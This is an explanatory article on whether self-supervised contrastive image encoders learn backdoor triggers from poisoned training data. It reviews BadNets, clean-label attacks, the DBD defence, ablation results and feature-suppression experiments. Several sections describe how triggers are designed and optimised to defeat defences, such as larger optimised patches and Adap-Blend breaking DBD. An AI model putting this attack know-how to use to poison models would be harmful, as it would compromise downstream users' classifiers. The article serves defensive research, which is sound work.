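# Whether self-supervised pretraining on poisoned data learns backdoor triggers as features

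## Contrastive learning, backdoors and three possible outcomes

Self-supervised pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled data. For images, it produces an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a vector of numbers called its features. Anyone who wants a classifier can then train a simple one on those features with a smaller labelled dataset. The unlabelled pictures often come from the web or other third parties, so an attacker may be able to slip in altered ones. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a fixed pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images and later to any image whose classification he wants to control.

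Researchers disagree about what happens to such a trigger when training uses no labels. Some argue that the encoder groups a triggered image with other images of the same real content, so the backdoor never forms. Others have trained encoders that respond to the trigger itself and associate it with a class.

### Backdoors in supervised training

The standard example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which added images of handwritten digits to the training set with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and the label changed to another digit. The trained network's error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean data. It gave digits with the bright pixel the attacker's chosen label more than 99.9% of the time. In a second experiment, with stickers on American stop signs, the network classified more than 90% of the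 stickered signs as speed-limit signs. Its last convolutional layer contained groups of neurons that fired only when the sticker was present. Such a group is an example of a trigger feature, a direction or region of feature space that responds to the trigger whatever else the image shows.

In a poison-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger on images from other classes and relabels them as the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to predict for triggered images. Anyone who checks the data can spot the wrong labels, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. A clean-label attack avoids this by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct.

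Correct labels make the attack harder, at least in supervised training. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) added a plain trigger only to target-class images, and the attack mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, its success rate passed 50% for only one class. They explain that a network can already classify a picture of a bird from the bird, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. They then distorted the poisoned images slightly, making the bird hard for a network to recognise but not for a person, and the trigger became the easier cue. Clean-label attacks have improved since. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, still divides the field into clean-label and poison-label attacks (it calls the latter "dirty-label") and describes a 2023 attack that succeeds at very small poisoning rates (the share of all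 training images that carry the trigger).

In both kinds of attack, the label links the trigger to the target class. Without the labels in a poison-label dataset, nothing in a picture of a dog with a white square on it connects the picture to "cat". In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) give this dependence on labels as the reason supervised attacks often do not carry over to label-free training.

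In a clean-label dataset, by contrast, the trigger appears only on images of one class, so the association between trigger and class remains in the images even without the labels. Whether an encoder learns this association depends on the training method.

### Training without labels

Most of the experiments use contrastive learning. The training program makes two randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of each image, called views, which form a positive pair. The encoder turns each view into a feature vector, and a small network called the projection head maps that vector to a shorter one (128 numbers in the experiments of Li and colleagues). Training adjusts both networks so that the projected vectors of a positive pair become similar, while those from different images, called negative pairs, become dissimilar. After training, the user discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

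The usual loss is InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, a paper from 2018, introduced. For one view $x$ it reads

$$
\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log \frac{\exp(z \cdot z^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(z \cdot z^{+}/\tau) + \sum_{x^{-} \in N_x} \exp(z \cdot z^{-}/\tau)}
$$

Here $z$ is the projected vector of $x$, and $z^{+}$ is that of $x^{+}$, the other view of the same image. $N_x$ is a set of views of other images, and $z^{-}$ is the projected vector of a view $x^{-}$ in $N_x$. The dot product measures similarity and runs from −1 to 1 when the vectors are scaled to length one. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability a classifier would give to $x^{+}$ if it had to pick the other view of the same image from $x^{+}$ and the views in $N_x$.

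If $\tau$ is 0.5, the partner has similarity 0.9 and two other images have similarity 0.1 each, the loss is about 0.34. If the similarity of one of those other images rises to 0.9, the loss rises to about 0.79. To keep the loss low, the encoder needs features that the two views share and that other images mostly lack.

A trigger can fit that description. The 2018 paper shows that, at the optimum, the score inside the loss estimates a density ratio, which is how much more probable the second view is given the first than it is in general. If a trigger appears on 1% of the images, seeing it in one view makes it 100 times more likely to appear in the other view than in a view picked at random. For membership in one of ten equally common classes, the ratio is only 10. By this arithmetic, the trigger is a better clue for matching views than the object's class, provided that it survives the cropping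 and recolouring in both views. But the trigger alone is not enough, because about five images in a batch of 512 would carry it, and the encoder must use their other content to tell them apart.

The optimum is an idealisation. The 2018 paper also presented the InfoNCE loss as a bound on mutual information, roughly how much one view reveals about the other, and this reading became popular. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their corrected version estimates it accurately but gives no better features for later tasks. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence about how much of an image, including any trigger, the features retain.

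Researchers usually evaluate an encoder by training a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, compute features for a labelled dataset and fit a linear classifier to them. If the classifier is accurate, flat boundaries can separate the classes in the encoder's feature space.

Some methods use no negative pairs. They risk collapse, where the encoder gives every image the same vector and so matches every positive pair perfectly. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, avoided this with two networks. Their method, BYOL, trains an "online" network, with a small predictor on top, to predict the output of a "target" network for the other view. The target network receives no gradient; its weights are a slow moving average of the online network's. Later in 2020, Chen and He, in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, showed that the moving average is not essential.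 Their SimSiam uses one network for both views, keeps the predictor and treats one side of each comparison as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. On the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection, a linear probe reached 67.7% accuracy with this "stop-gradient" and 0.1%, which is chance, without it. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) attributes the stop-gradient's effect to a part of the gradient that counteracts the component all the vectors share.

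BYOL and SimSiam have no term that pushes two poisoned images apart, but they still pull together the two views of each poisoned image, so a trigger present in both views can help match them. Some evidence suggests that negative pairs make training more sensitive to what the views share. When random crops were the only alteration, Grill and colleagues found that BYOL lost much less accuracy than SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method. They only suspect that BYOL's lack of negative pairs is the reason.

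### Where a triggered image can end up

Imagine an encoder trained on poisoned data, and a new photograph of a ship with the trigger added. The attacker's target class is "cat".

The triggered ship may stay among the other ships in feature space. A classifier trained on clean labels then labels it "ship", and the attack fails. Poisoned labels do some harm, but probably not much. If a few triggered ships in the labelled data are labelled "cat", they lie among many correctly labelled ships, and a linear classifier will tend to follow the majority. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) rely on this outcome for their defence in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, and compare the situation to ordinary training with noisy labels. The harm could be greater if a faint trace of the trigger remains in the features, too weak to move the ship but strong enough for a classifier trained on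 the wrong labels to use.

The ship may instead join a cluster of triggered images, whatever they show. If the labels are clean and the labelled set contains no triggered images, the classifier has not been trained on any example from that region, so its answer depends on which side of its boundaries the cluster happens to fall. Accuracy suffers, but the attacker does not control which wrong answer the classifier gives. Gu and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2017 with an encoder trained on labels. They kept the convolutional layers of a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network without the backdoor lost 2.5 points when the trigger was added.

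Poisoned labels change the result for such a cluster. If all its members are labelled "cat", the classifier needs only one boundary around the cluster for the backdoor to work. In a clean-label attack, every triggered image in the labelled set really is a cat. The classifier still learns to label that region "cat", so it also labels a triggered image of a ship "cat".

The remaining possibility is that the triggered ship's representation lands among those of clean cats. This is the worst case for the user, who can collect new labelled data with no triggered images, check every label and still end up with a backdoored classifier. Poisoned labels would only strengthen the backdoor. The trigger may also move an image's representation only part of the way, leaving it near a decision boundary.

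The dispute depends on which images researchers examine. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned training image truly belongs to the target class. If that class is cats and the encoder places triggered cats among the other cats after label-free training, it may have discarded the trigger or learned it as a mark of cats. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by using triggered test images from other classes, such as ships, dogs and lorries.

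A poison-label attack does not have this ambiguity, because its poisoned training images come from classes other than the target. But without labels, it also lacks the association between trigger and class that a clean-label attack leaves in the pixels. If triggered ships stay grouped with other ships under a poison-label attack, that is little evidence of what the encoder would do when only cats carry the trigger.

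### Measuring the outcome

Much of the evidence comes from plots made with t-SNE, a method that reduces features with hundreds of dimensions to a flat plot and is designed to keep near neighbours close together. These plots are good for spotting groups, but the gaps between groups and their apparent sizes are unreliable, and the layout changes with the settings and the points included. Huang and colleagues used them to compare training with and without labels on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They plotted all the poisoned images for the supervised networks but only 30% for the label-free ones, with 10% of the clean images in both cases. Some of the visible difference in density must come from this difference in sampling. One of their label-free plots also shows a clean-label attack, for which both accounts predict that poisoned images will lie near their true class.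 Huang and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeeded on test images.

Counting neighbours in the full feature space avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional plot. Li and colleagues define an "entanglement ratio" to measure how much triggered images mix with clean target-class images. They sample 800 clean images from each class and 800 poisoned images, then find the nearest neighbours in that sample of another 1,000 clean target-class images. The ratio is the share of those neighbours that are poisoned. If all ten CIFAR-10 classes and the poisoned images were mixed at random, it would be one in eleven, or about 9%. If poisoned images were interchangeable with clean target-class images and both were well separated from everything else, it would be about half. The ratio is decisive only when the poisoned images in the sample come from other classes. If the target class were cats,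 for example, triggered cat images would sit near clean ones even if the encoder ignored the trigger.

The attack success rate deals with this by definition. Turner and colleagues write it as

$$
\Pr\left[\, h(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\middle|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}} \,\right]
$$

where $x$ is a test image with true class $y$, $T$ adds the trigger, $h$ is the whole classifier and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the target class. The condition after the bar removes the images that belong in the target class anyway.

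Even a low attack success rate has to be compared with the rate at which clean images are misclassified as the target class. A probe that is 82% accurate on ten classes misclassifies 18% of clean images, and if these errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2% of ships will be classified as cats without a trigger. The attack success rate also depends on both the encoder and the classifier. If an encoder groups triggered images in their own cluster, the rate can be low or high depending on the labels used to train the classifier.

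Some experiments instead measure false positives, the number of test images from other classes that the classifier wrongly assigns to the target class. The useful figure is how much this number rises when the trigger is added. On a test set with 100 classes and 50 images in each, 4,950 images lie outside the target class, so 495 false positives on triggered images equal an attack success rate of 10%. Papers on detecting poisoned data use the same term for clean images that a filter flags as poisoned.

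### Why captions are a separate question

Contrastive training also works on images paired with text, and people often call this self-supervised too, because nobody assigns class labels by hand. The positive pair is then a picture and its caption, and a second encoder handles the text. The loss can have the same form as InfoNCE, but an attacker who controls the captions can put the trigger on photographs of ships, dogs and lorries and give each a caption about a cat. Training then pulls the triggered images directly towards the text for "cat". The caption acts much like a false label, so this is close to a poison-label attack, and its success would not show that an encoder can connect a trigger to a class from pixels alone. With images only, both halves of every positive pair come from the same picture, so the attacker has to rely on which pictures carry the trigger and on what remains in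 their augmented views.

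## The claim that triggered images stay with their true class

If an image of a ship with the trigger added stays among the other ship images in feature space, a developer should be able to stop a backdoor from forming by ignoring the labels in the first part of training. Huang and colleagues built a defence on this idea in 2022, and researchers have used it as a baseline since.

They first trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 images poisoned by each of two attacks, once with the labels and once with SimCLR, which doesn't use labels. For BadNets, they put a 2×2-pixel square on images from other classes and changed the labels to "cat". For the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, they slightly distorted images of real cats and put the same square only on those.

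In the t-SNE plots of the networks trained with labels, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster under both attacks. In the plots of the encoders trained without labels, the poisoned images were scattered among the clean ones, and Huang and colleagues judged them to be close to their true classes.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, SimCLR alters each view heavily, with random crops, flips, colour changes and blur, and they argue that this damages the trigger too much for the encoder to learn it. Second, without labels, nothing connects the trigger to the target class. Their explanation depends mainly on the first reason, because a trigger that survived would still be a better clue for matching views than the object's class, even at the 5% poisoning rate usual in these experiments. They did not repeat the training with milder alterations, so the explanation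 is plausible but untested.

Their defence, which they call decoupling-based backdoor defence or DBD, has three stages:

1. SimCLR trains the encoder on all the images without labels, for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The encoders in the plots had 1,000.
2. The developer freezes the encoder and trains a classifier on its features, using all the labels, including the poisoned ones. A triggered ship labelled "cat" should now have a high loss, because it sits among ships with the label "ship". The classifier uses symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed for noisy labels, which widens the gap between poisoned and clean images. The developer then trusts the labels of the half of the dataset with the lowest loss and discards the rest.
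3. A semi-supervised method called MixMatch retrains the whole network, encoder included, on the labelled and unlabelled halves together. The program chooses the trusted half again after every epoch.

Huang and colleagues also tested two other attacks. Blended lays a "Hello Kitty" picture over the whole image at 10% strength, and WaNet warps the image slightly. Without a defence, all four attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of triggered CIFAR-10 test images. With DBD, the rate was below 2% for all four, and accuracy on clean images fell from about 94% to between 90% and 92%. On 30 classes of ImageNet and 30 faces from the VGGFace2 dataset, the three poison-label attacks succeeded less than 0.4% of the time. The results were similar when BYOL or MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, replaced SimCLR.

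### How much of the protection comes from the encoder

These figures describe a finished classifier after filtering and retraining. To find out what each part contributed, Huang and colleagues removed parts of the defence and measured the attack success rate again on CIFAR-10:

| Training | BadNets | Blended | Label-consistent | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 98.25% | 99.19% | 98.64% |
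| Full defence, but with an encoder trained on labels | 100% | 99.93% | 98.50% | 98.40% |
| Frozen label-free encoder, ordinary cross-entropy classifier | 5.20% | 12.19% | 5.87% | 9.48% |
| Frozen label-free encoder, symmetric cross-entropy classifier | 5.12% | 6.24% | 5.43% | 7.08% |
| Full defence | 0.96% | 1.73% | 0.34% | 0.39% |

The row with ordinary cross-entropy is the best evidence about the encoder because it involves no filtering or retraining. The classifier was trained on every poisoned label and still learned little of the backdoor. The row above it is not an exact counterpart, since it keeps the later stages of the defence. But those stages failed completely when the encoder was trained on poisoned labels, so the defence needed an encoder trained without labels.

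Ordinary errors would keep the rate above zero even if the encoder ignored the trigger. These classifiers were about 82% accurate, so ordinary errors alone would give a rate of about 2% if they were spread evenly across the other classes. The measured rates are 2.5 to 6 times that.

Part of the excess may be unrelated to the trigger. Networks often mistake dogs for cats, so "cat" probably gets more than an even share of errors. In the three poison-label attacks, the classifier also trained on 2,500 images of other things mislabelled "cat", which could make it slightly more likely to label any image "cat". Counting how many clean images from other classes the same classifier labels "cat" would test this, but the published table gives only accuracy and attack success.

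The differences between the attacks suggest that some trace of the trigger remained. The two attacks that use a small square have rates of 5.20% and 5.87%, while the two that change the whole image reach 12.19% and 9.48%. A random crop can remove a small square from a view but not a pattern that covers the whole image. This ordering is consistent with the alterations protecting the encoder by damaging the trigger, and it implies that a trigger that withstands them better would leave a stronger trace.

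The rate also depends on the classifier. With symmetric cross-entropy, the rate for Blended falls by almost half, although accuracy hardly changes and the classifier still uses frozen features learned without labels. This could happen if the features contain a weak trace of the trigger and one classifier uses it more than the other. The table gives one figure for each case and no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be chance.

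After the full defence, the classifiers are about 92% accurate. If their errors were spread evenly across the wrong classes, about 0.9% of the other images would be classified as "cat". This is close to the measured rates, so ordinary errors could account for nearly all of them.

### The argument from small changes

Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, reached a similar position from the size of the trigger. They start with a simple linear classifier trained on poisoned labels. It has a weight vector $w_s$ for the true class, say "ship", and another, $w_t$, for the target class, and it chooses the class whose weights give the larger product with the image. Let $x$ be a clean ship and $\Delta$ the pattern that the attacker adds. Suppose that the classifier calls the triggered ship a cat and the clean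 ship a ship, each time by a margin of at least $m$:

$$
(w_t - w_s)\cdot(x + \Delta) \ge m, \qquad (w_s - w_t)\cdot x \ge m
$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$
(w_t - w_s)\cdot \Delta \ge 2m
$$

The trigger has to shift the scores towards "cat" enough to cancel the ship's own margin and then put "cat" ahead by $m$, so training on false labels produces a strong response to a faint pattern. Wang and colleagues reason that training without labels doesn't require this response. A picture and its triggered copy differ very little, so their features should be similar.

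They present the last step as a hypothesis, and it is the weak point of the argument. Their inequality describes a classifier that responds strongly to a very small change because training rewards that response. Contrastive training ignores the labels, but it can still reward a response to a faint pattern in both views. The argument therefore needs the trigger to be useless for matching the two views, as well as small.

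Their experiments offer firmer support. They trained a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images poisoned by their version of BadNets, which adds a 3×3 patch of noise. For each training image, they found its 2,500 nearest neighbours in feature space and rejected the image if the most common label among them differed from its own. This removed about 97% of the poisoned images and 11% of the clean ones.

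This count in the full feature space shows that most poisoned images did not lie among the clean images of the target class. It also makes a tight cluster of poisoned images unlikely, because each image in it would have 999 neighbours with the target label. The image would then pass the filter unless a single clean class supplied about two thirds of its other 1,501 neighbours.

The filter missed about 32 poisoned images, enough to give a network trained with labels on the filtered data an attack success rate of 68.9%. Wang and colleagues therefore put back many of the rejected images, choosing those whose neighbours agreed strongly on a label and giving them that label. The training data then included ships that carried the trigger and were labelled "ship", and the attack success rate fell to 4.2%. This correction works only if the neighbours' labels mostly match the true class. Across four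 triggers, the complete method left attack success rates between 1.3% and 4.9%.

### Triggers designed against a particular encoder

An attacker who knows about these defences can try to design a trigger that the encoder will not ignore. Huang and colleagues gave their imagined attacker the whole clean dataset and an encoder of the same design as the defender's, then optimised a trigger to gather poisoned images into a cluster far from every class. The trigger could change all 32×32 pixels and did not have to stay hidden.

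The attack succeeded 99.70% of the time on an undefended network but only 1.02% of the time against DBD. Huang and colleagues think it failed against DBD because the trigger suited only the encoder they had optimised it for, and the defender trains a new encoder from different random starting weights.

Wang and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they optimised a patch in the top left corner to move images towards the average features of the target class, again using a substitute for the defender's encoder. The attack success rate against their defence was 9.1% with a 3×3 patch and 33.4% with an 11×11 patch, which covers 12% of the image. Against a second version of the defence, which replaces the count of neighbours with a score for similarity to each class, the rate was 37.9%. Wang and colleagues call their method robust even under these attacks, and the rates are well below the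 96% to 100% seen without a defence. But ordinary errors would put far fewer than a third of the triggered images in the target class.

The larger patches apparently kept some of their effect on an encoder the attacker had never seen, so retraining from new random weights cannot fully explain DBD's success. The two experiments differ in what the trigger was meant to do and in the steps after the encoder, and either difference could explain the gap. Both optimised the trigger on an encoder that was already fixed, whereas later attacks simulate how the poisoned images would change the training.

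### Which images carried the trigger

Huang and colleagues also tested the BadNets square in each corner and in the centre, and at sizes from one pixel to 4×4. DBD kept the attack success rate at or below 1.41% in every test. The square's position was fixed in each test, and a small patch in a fixed corner often falls outside one of the two crops. A patch in the centre is harder to crop out, yet the rate there was only 0.51%. These figures come from the full defence, so they cannot show whether the encoder alone did equally well with the square in the centre.

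A more serious limit is that BadNets, Blended and WaNet are poison-label attacks, so without the labels nothing links triggered images to cats. The three attacks can therefore test whether an encoder detects a trigger, but not whether it would associate the trigger with a class if the images themselves linked the two.

Only the label-consistent attack offers a test of this claim, since every poisoned image is a cat. But the distortion added to those cats makes the result hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues describe the poisoned images in the main text as lying close to their true class, but in an appendix they say the images are separated into different areas of feature space because the distorted cats resemble other classes to a network.

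If the appendix is right, the trigger appeared on images that the encoder treated as a mixture of classes, much as in a poison-label attack, and little linked it to cats. If the main text is right, the plot shows triggered cats near clean cats, which fits both accounts of what encoders learn. In either case, we don't know what would happen if the trigger were placed on ordinary, undistorted cats.

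The low final rate for this attack does not prove that triggered images stay with their true class either. The second stage picks out poisoned images by their loss, and among images labelled "cat" it did little better than chance. Huang and colleagues report that 33% of the 2,250 "cat" images with the highest loss were poisoned, against 25% of all images with that label. Yet only 13 of the 1,250 poisoned images ended up in the trusted half of the whole dataset. That half probably contained few images labelled "cat", poisoned or clean, because cats are hard to classify and tend to have a high loss. If so, the defence benefited from the choice of target class.

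Earlier attacks had already put triggers on undistorted images of one class. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Saha, Tejankar and colleagues pasted a patch at random places on images from a single category, added them to the training set and ran a standard label-free method. Their explanation, almost the reverse of Huang and colleagues', is that the patch looks much the same in both views, so an encoder can lower its loss by learning to detect it.

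Huang and colleagues cite this attack and two others on self-supervised learning, but exclude all three, saying they need control over other parts of training, such as the loss. But the procedure of Saha and colleagues changes only the images. *DEFUSE* (2026), a defence for self-supervised encoders, treats attackers who can only add data separately from those who control all of pretraining.

CTRL, a later attack, also requires only poisoned data. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) describes an attacker who plants poisoned images in public sources and waits for someone to collect them. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, lists CTRL as a data-poisoning attack that leaves the labels correct. Baoyuan Wu, who led that comparison, was also a corresponding author of the DBD paper.

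### What later tests found

Several groups have rerun DBD, and the original results hold up well for ordinary triggers. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) reports attack success rates between 0.95% and 1.96% for six attacks on CIFAR-10. Also in 2022, Wang and colleagues measured rates of 0.7% to 1.5% for their four triggers. Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, found rates below 0.6% on their own selections of 30 ImageNet classes and 30 faces. Four of their CIFAR-10 figures for DBD match the original ones after rounding, so they probably copied those figures instead of rerunning the tests.

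SIG, one of the six attacks in *Training with More Confidence*, adds a faint pattern to the whole image, and Wu and colleagues classify it as a clean-label attack. If the paper's test kept the labels correct, it came close to the missing case, a trigger that cropping cannot remove and that appears only on images of the target class. If the encoder had learned the pattern as a sign of the class, those images would have had a low loss in the second stage, and DBD would have classed them as trustworthy. But the attack success rate was only 1.51%. This is evidence against the idea that any pattern covering the image will become a trigger feature, although the figure is for the finished classifier and not for the encoder.

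Sabolić and colleagues also test the encoder more cleanly by running their own defence with three encoders: SimCLR trained on the poisoned images, a network trained on labels, and CLIP, which was already trained on captioned pictures from the web. The defence estimates how each class's features are distributed, removes images that fit another class better than their labelled one, and corrects some of the labels.

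Against Blended, the attack success rate was 0.77% with SimCLR, 0.88% with CLIP and 76.40% with the network trained on labels. SimCLR and CLIP also gave similar results for BadNets and WaNet. Training on the poisoned images made little difference to SimCLR's usefulness, which strongly supports the original claim for these three triggers.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2025) also reports that triggers designed for supervised classifiers have limited effect on self-supervised encoders, but it attributes this to a different cause, the overlap between the feature distributions of triggered and augmented images. On this account, a trigger can survive augmentation and still fail if the encoder treats it like another change of colour or blur. The paper's attack therefore optimises triggers to separate the two distributions.

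DBD also failed against one of the triggers that Wang and colleagues tested in 2022, a chessboard pattern that changes every other pixel by 3 steps out of 255. The attack success rate rose to nearly 100% when they increased the number of poisoned images. In the 2024 comparison by Wu and colleagues, the attack success rate against DBD rose in most cases as the poisoning rate increased from 0.1% to 10%. Huang and colleagues, who developed DBD, had reported that it still prevented backdoors at a poisoning rate of 20%.

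An attack called Adap-Blend did even more damage with only 1% of the images poisoned. It is designed to keep poisoned and clean images from separating in feature space, since many defences look for that separation. In tests by Sabolić and colleagues, it succeeded 64.9% of the time without a defence and 99.97% of the time with DBD.

The evidence suggests that the label-free encoder had not learned the trigger. Sabolić and colleagues found that SimCLR still placed the Adap-Blend images in dense regions of their original classes. Their defence, which relies on those features, reduced the attack success rate to 0.22%. Wang and colleagues' defence also used a SimCLR encoder, and in the chessboard test it remained effective with 10% of the images poisoned.

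The problem probably starts in the last stage of DBD, which retrains the encoder with labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that if the filter passes a few poisoned images by mistake, the network learns some of the backdoor from them, and more poisoned images then pass in the next round. The finished classifier's attack success rate can therefore be a misleading measure of the encoder, because retraining may remove a weakness the encoder had or create a backdoor it did not contain.

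Other results concern the encoder itself, and they narrow the claim. Sabolić and colleagues plotted SimCLR features for CIFAR-10 with aeroplanes as the target class. Images with the BadNets square stayed near their true classes, as Huang and colleagues had found, but images from the label-consistent attack moved away from the clean images altogether. Sabolić and colleagues attribute this to strong changes in the images, such as the adversarial distortion, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder had learned the square.

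Their experiment with a strong version of BadNets on ImageNet is harder to reconcile with the original account. The attack uses no adversarial distortion, and the false labels play no part in training the encoder. Even so, the poisoned images lay far from the other clean classes. So at least one visible trigger led an encoder trained without labels to place images away from their true class.

With the images in that position, poisoned labels should be enough to create the backdoor. Yet the same paper reports an attack success rate of only 0.54% for DBD against BadNets on those 30 classes, with a 32×32-pixel logo as the trigger. The strong version may have been a different attack from the one tested, or the later stages of DBD may have removed the problem.

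A direct test would combine false labels with a trigger known to survive the crops, colour changes and blur, and measure the attack success rate before any filtering or retraining. The chessboard pattern of Wang and colleagues comes close, since it covers the whole picture, but it alternates from pixel to pixel, so resizing and blurring could easily erase it. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues measured how much of their triggers remained in the views.

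Even the contrast with supervised training is less sharp than it looks in the original plots. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used labels to train a network on BadNets images. The network had two parallel branches, one deep and one with only two layers. After one epoch, most poisoned images formed a tight cluster in the shallow branch's features. They were more dispersed in the deep branch's features, often near their true classes, although both branches had learned from the same poisoned labels. Where triggered images end up therefore also depends on the network and how long it has trained.

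## Random bits and overlaid digits that crowd out image content

Huang and colleagues assume that cropping and recolouring damage a trigger too much for the encoder to learn it. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) studied what happens when a pattern does survive in both views, with no attacker involved. They added signals of a known size to ordinary images and measured how much of the original content the encoder still learned.

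In feature suppression, two kinds of information both help to match the views, but the encoder may learn one and neglect the other. Colour is the familiar example. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder can match them without recognising what they show. SimCLR changes the colours at random to make this cue less reliable. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reports that leaving out the colour changes lowered a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet from 67.9% to 45.7%, while leaving out the random flips lowered it by 0.6 points.

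This supports part of Huang and colleagues' explanation, because the right alteration can stop an encoder from relying on an easy cue. It also suggests that an encoder will use an easy cue if the alterations leave it intact.

### Signals of a known size

Chen and colleagues gave every image a random binary number and stored each bit in an extra channel beside the red, green and blue ones, with the same value at every pixel. SimCLR altered only the colour channels, so both views of an image carried the same number. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely, judging by a linear probe. Accuracy also fell quickly on MNIST handwritten digits and ImageNet as bits were added. Other contrastive losses and batch sizes didn't prevent this. A lower temperature helped slightly, but produced a worse encoder when there were no added bits.

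A few random bits can crowd out image content because they are enough to distinguish most images in a batch. Two bits have four possible values, so in a batch of 512, about 128 images share each value, and the encoder needs the picture to tell them apart. Fifteen bits have 32,768 possible values, so images in the batch rarely share one, and the encoder can match nearly every pair by the bits alone. On their project page, Chen and colleagues report that the model learns the added bits quickly and then stops improving. Larger batches are not a practical solution, because the batch size has to grow exponentially with the number of bits. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would need a batch of more than a billion images.

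A larger feature vector helps in some cases. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two random bits and networks of different widths. Accuracy on the finer of two sets of class labels rose from 34.4% with the narrowest network to 76.7% with the widest. A wider network would probably do better even without the bits, so part of this gain may be unrelated to suppression. They also found that larger feature vectors did not solve the problem on MNIST with 15 bits.

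Chen and colleagues also laid MNIST digits over ImageNet photographs, copying one digit to nine fixed places on each photograph before SimCLR cropped and recoloured it. As they increased the number of distinct digit images in the training set, the probe classified digits more accurately and ImageNet classes much less accurately. The accuracy of a network trained with ImageNet labels barely changed. These results are more informative about backdoors than those with random bits, because the digits went through SimCLR's usual alterations and the encoder still learned them. Copying the digit nine times presumably helped, since most crops would contain at least one copy.

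A third experiment put two digits on a black canvas of 112×112 pixels. One digit was always 20×20 pixels, and the other ranged from that size up to 80×80. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the small digit:

| Size of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | 99.1% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 16.5% |
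| 40×40 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.2% | 16.6% |
| 50×50 | 99.2% | 87.5% | 96.5% | 16.6% |
| 60×60 | 99.1% | 24.9% | 88.5% | 16.6% |
| 80×80 | 99.0% | 20.3% | 39.9% | 16.5% |

Accuracy on the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout. This is less encouraging for an attacker, because a trigger is usually the smaller object in an image. The BadNets square that Huang and colleagues used covers 4 of an image's 1,024 pixels.

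Encoders don't always learn overlaid digits better than the photographs behind them. Li, Fan and colleagues used a dataset in which each digit sits on a randomly chosen photograph of an object, and the encoders learned the photograph but almost entirely missed the digit. Linear classifiers recognised the digit in 14.9% of images with SimCLR and 15.7% with MoCo, against 96.1% for a network trained on digit labels. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) combined MNIST digits with CIFAR pictures and found the opposite, with the digits learned better than the pictures. Whether encoders learn a signal seems to depend on its size, how often it repeats and whether it survives augmentation, not on whether it is natural or added.

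### How hard negatives change what the encoder learns

The lower temperature protected the small digit for longer. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) offers a possible reason. A shortcut here is a simple feature that solves the training task but is a poor basis for later tasks.

They first prove that minimising the InfoNCE loss does not guarantee that an encoder keeps or drops a given feature. In their model, an image has several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere, and the number of negative pairs is unlimited. For any one of these features, some encoder reaches the lowest possible loss while ignoring it, and another reaches the same loss while separating its values.

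Among 33 encoders trained on synthetic images that varied in colour, shape and texture, those with a lower loss were better at colour and worse at shape and texture. The encoders also differed in their training settings, so this correlation does not prove that reducing the loss caused the difference.

The difficulty of the negatives made a clearer difference. A negative is hard if the encoder currently gives it a vector similar to that of the image it is matching. Each negative counts in the loss in proportion to $\exp(s/\tau)$, where $s$ is its similarity and $\tau$ the temperature. A negative with similarity 0.9 counts about 5 times as much as one with similarity 0.1 at a temperature of 0.5, and almost 9 million times as much at 0.05. Robinson and colleagues made the task harder by lowering the temperature or choosing more hard negatives. With easy negatives, the encoders represented colour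 well and the other two features badly, and with hard negatives the pattern reversed.

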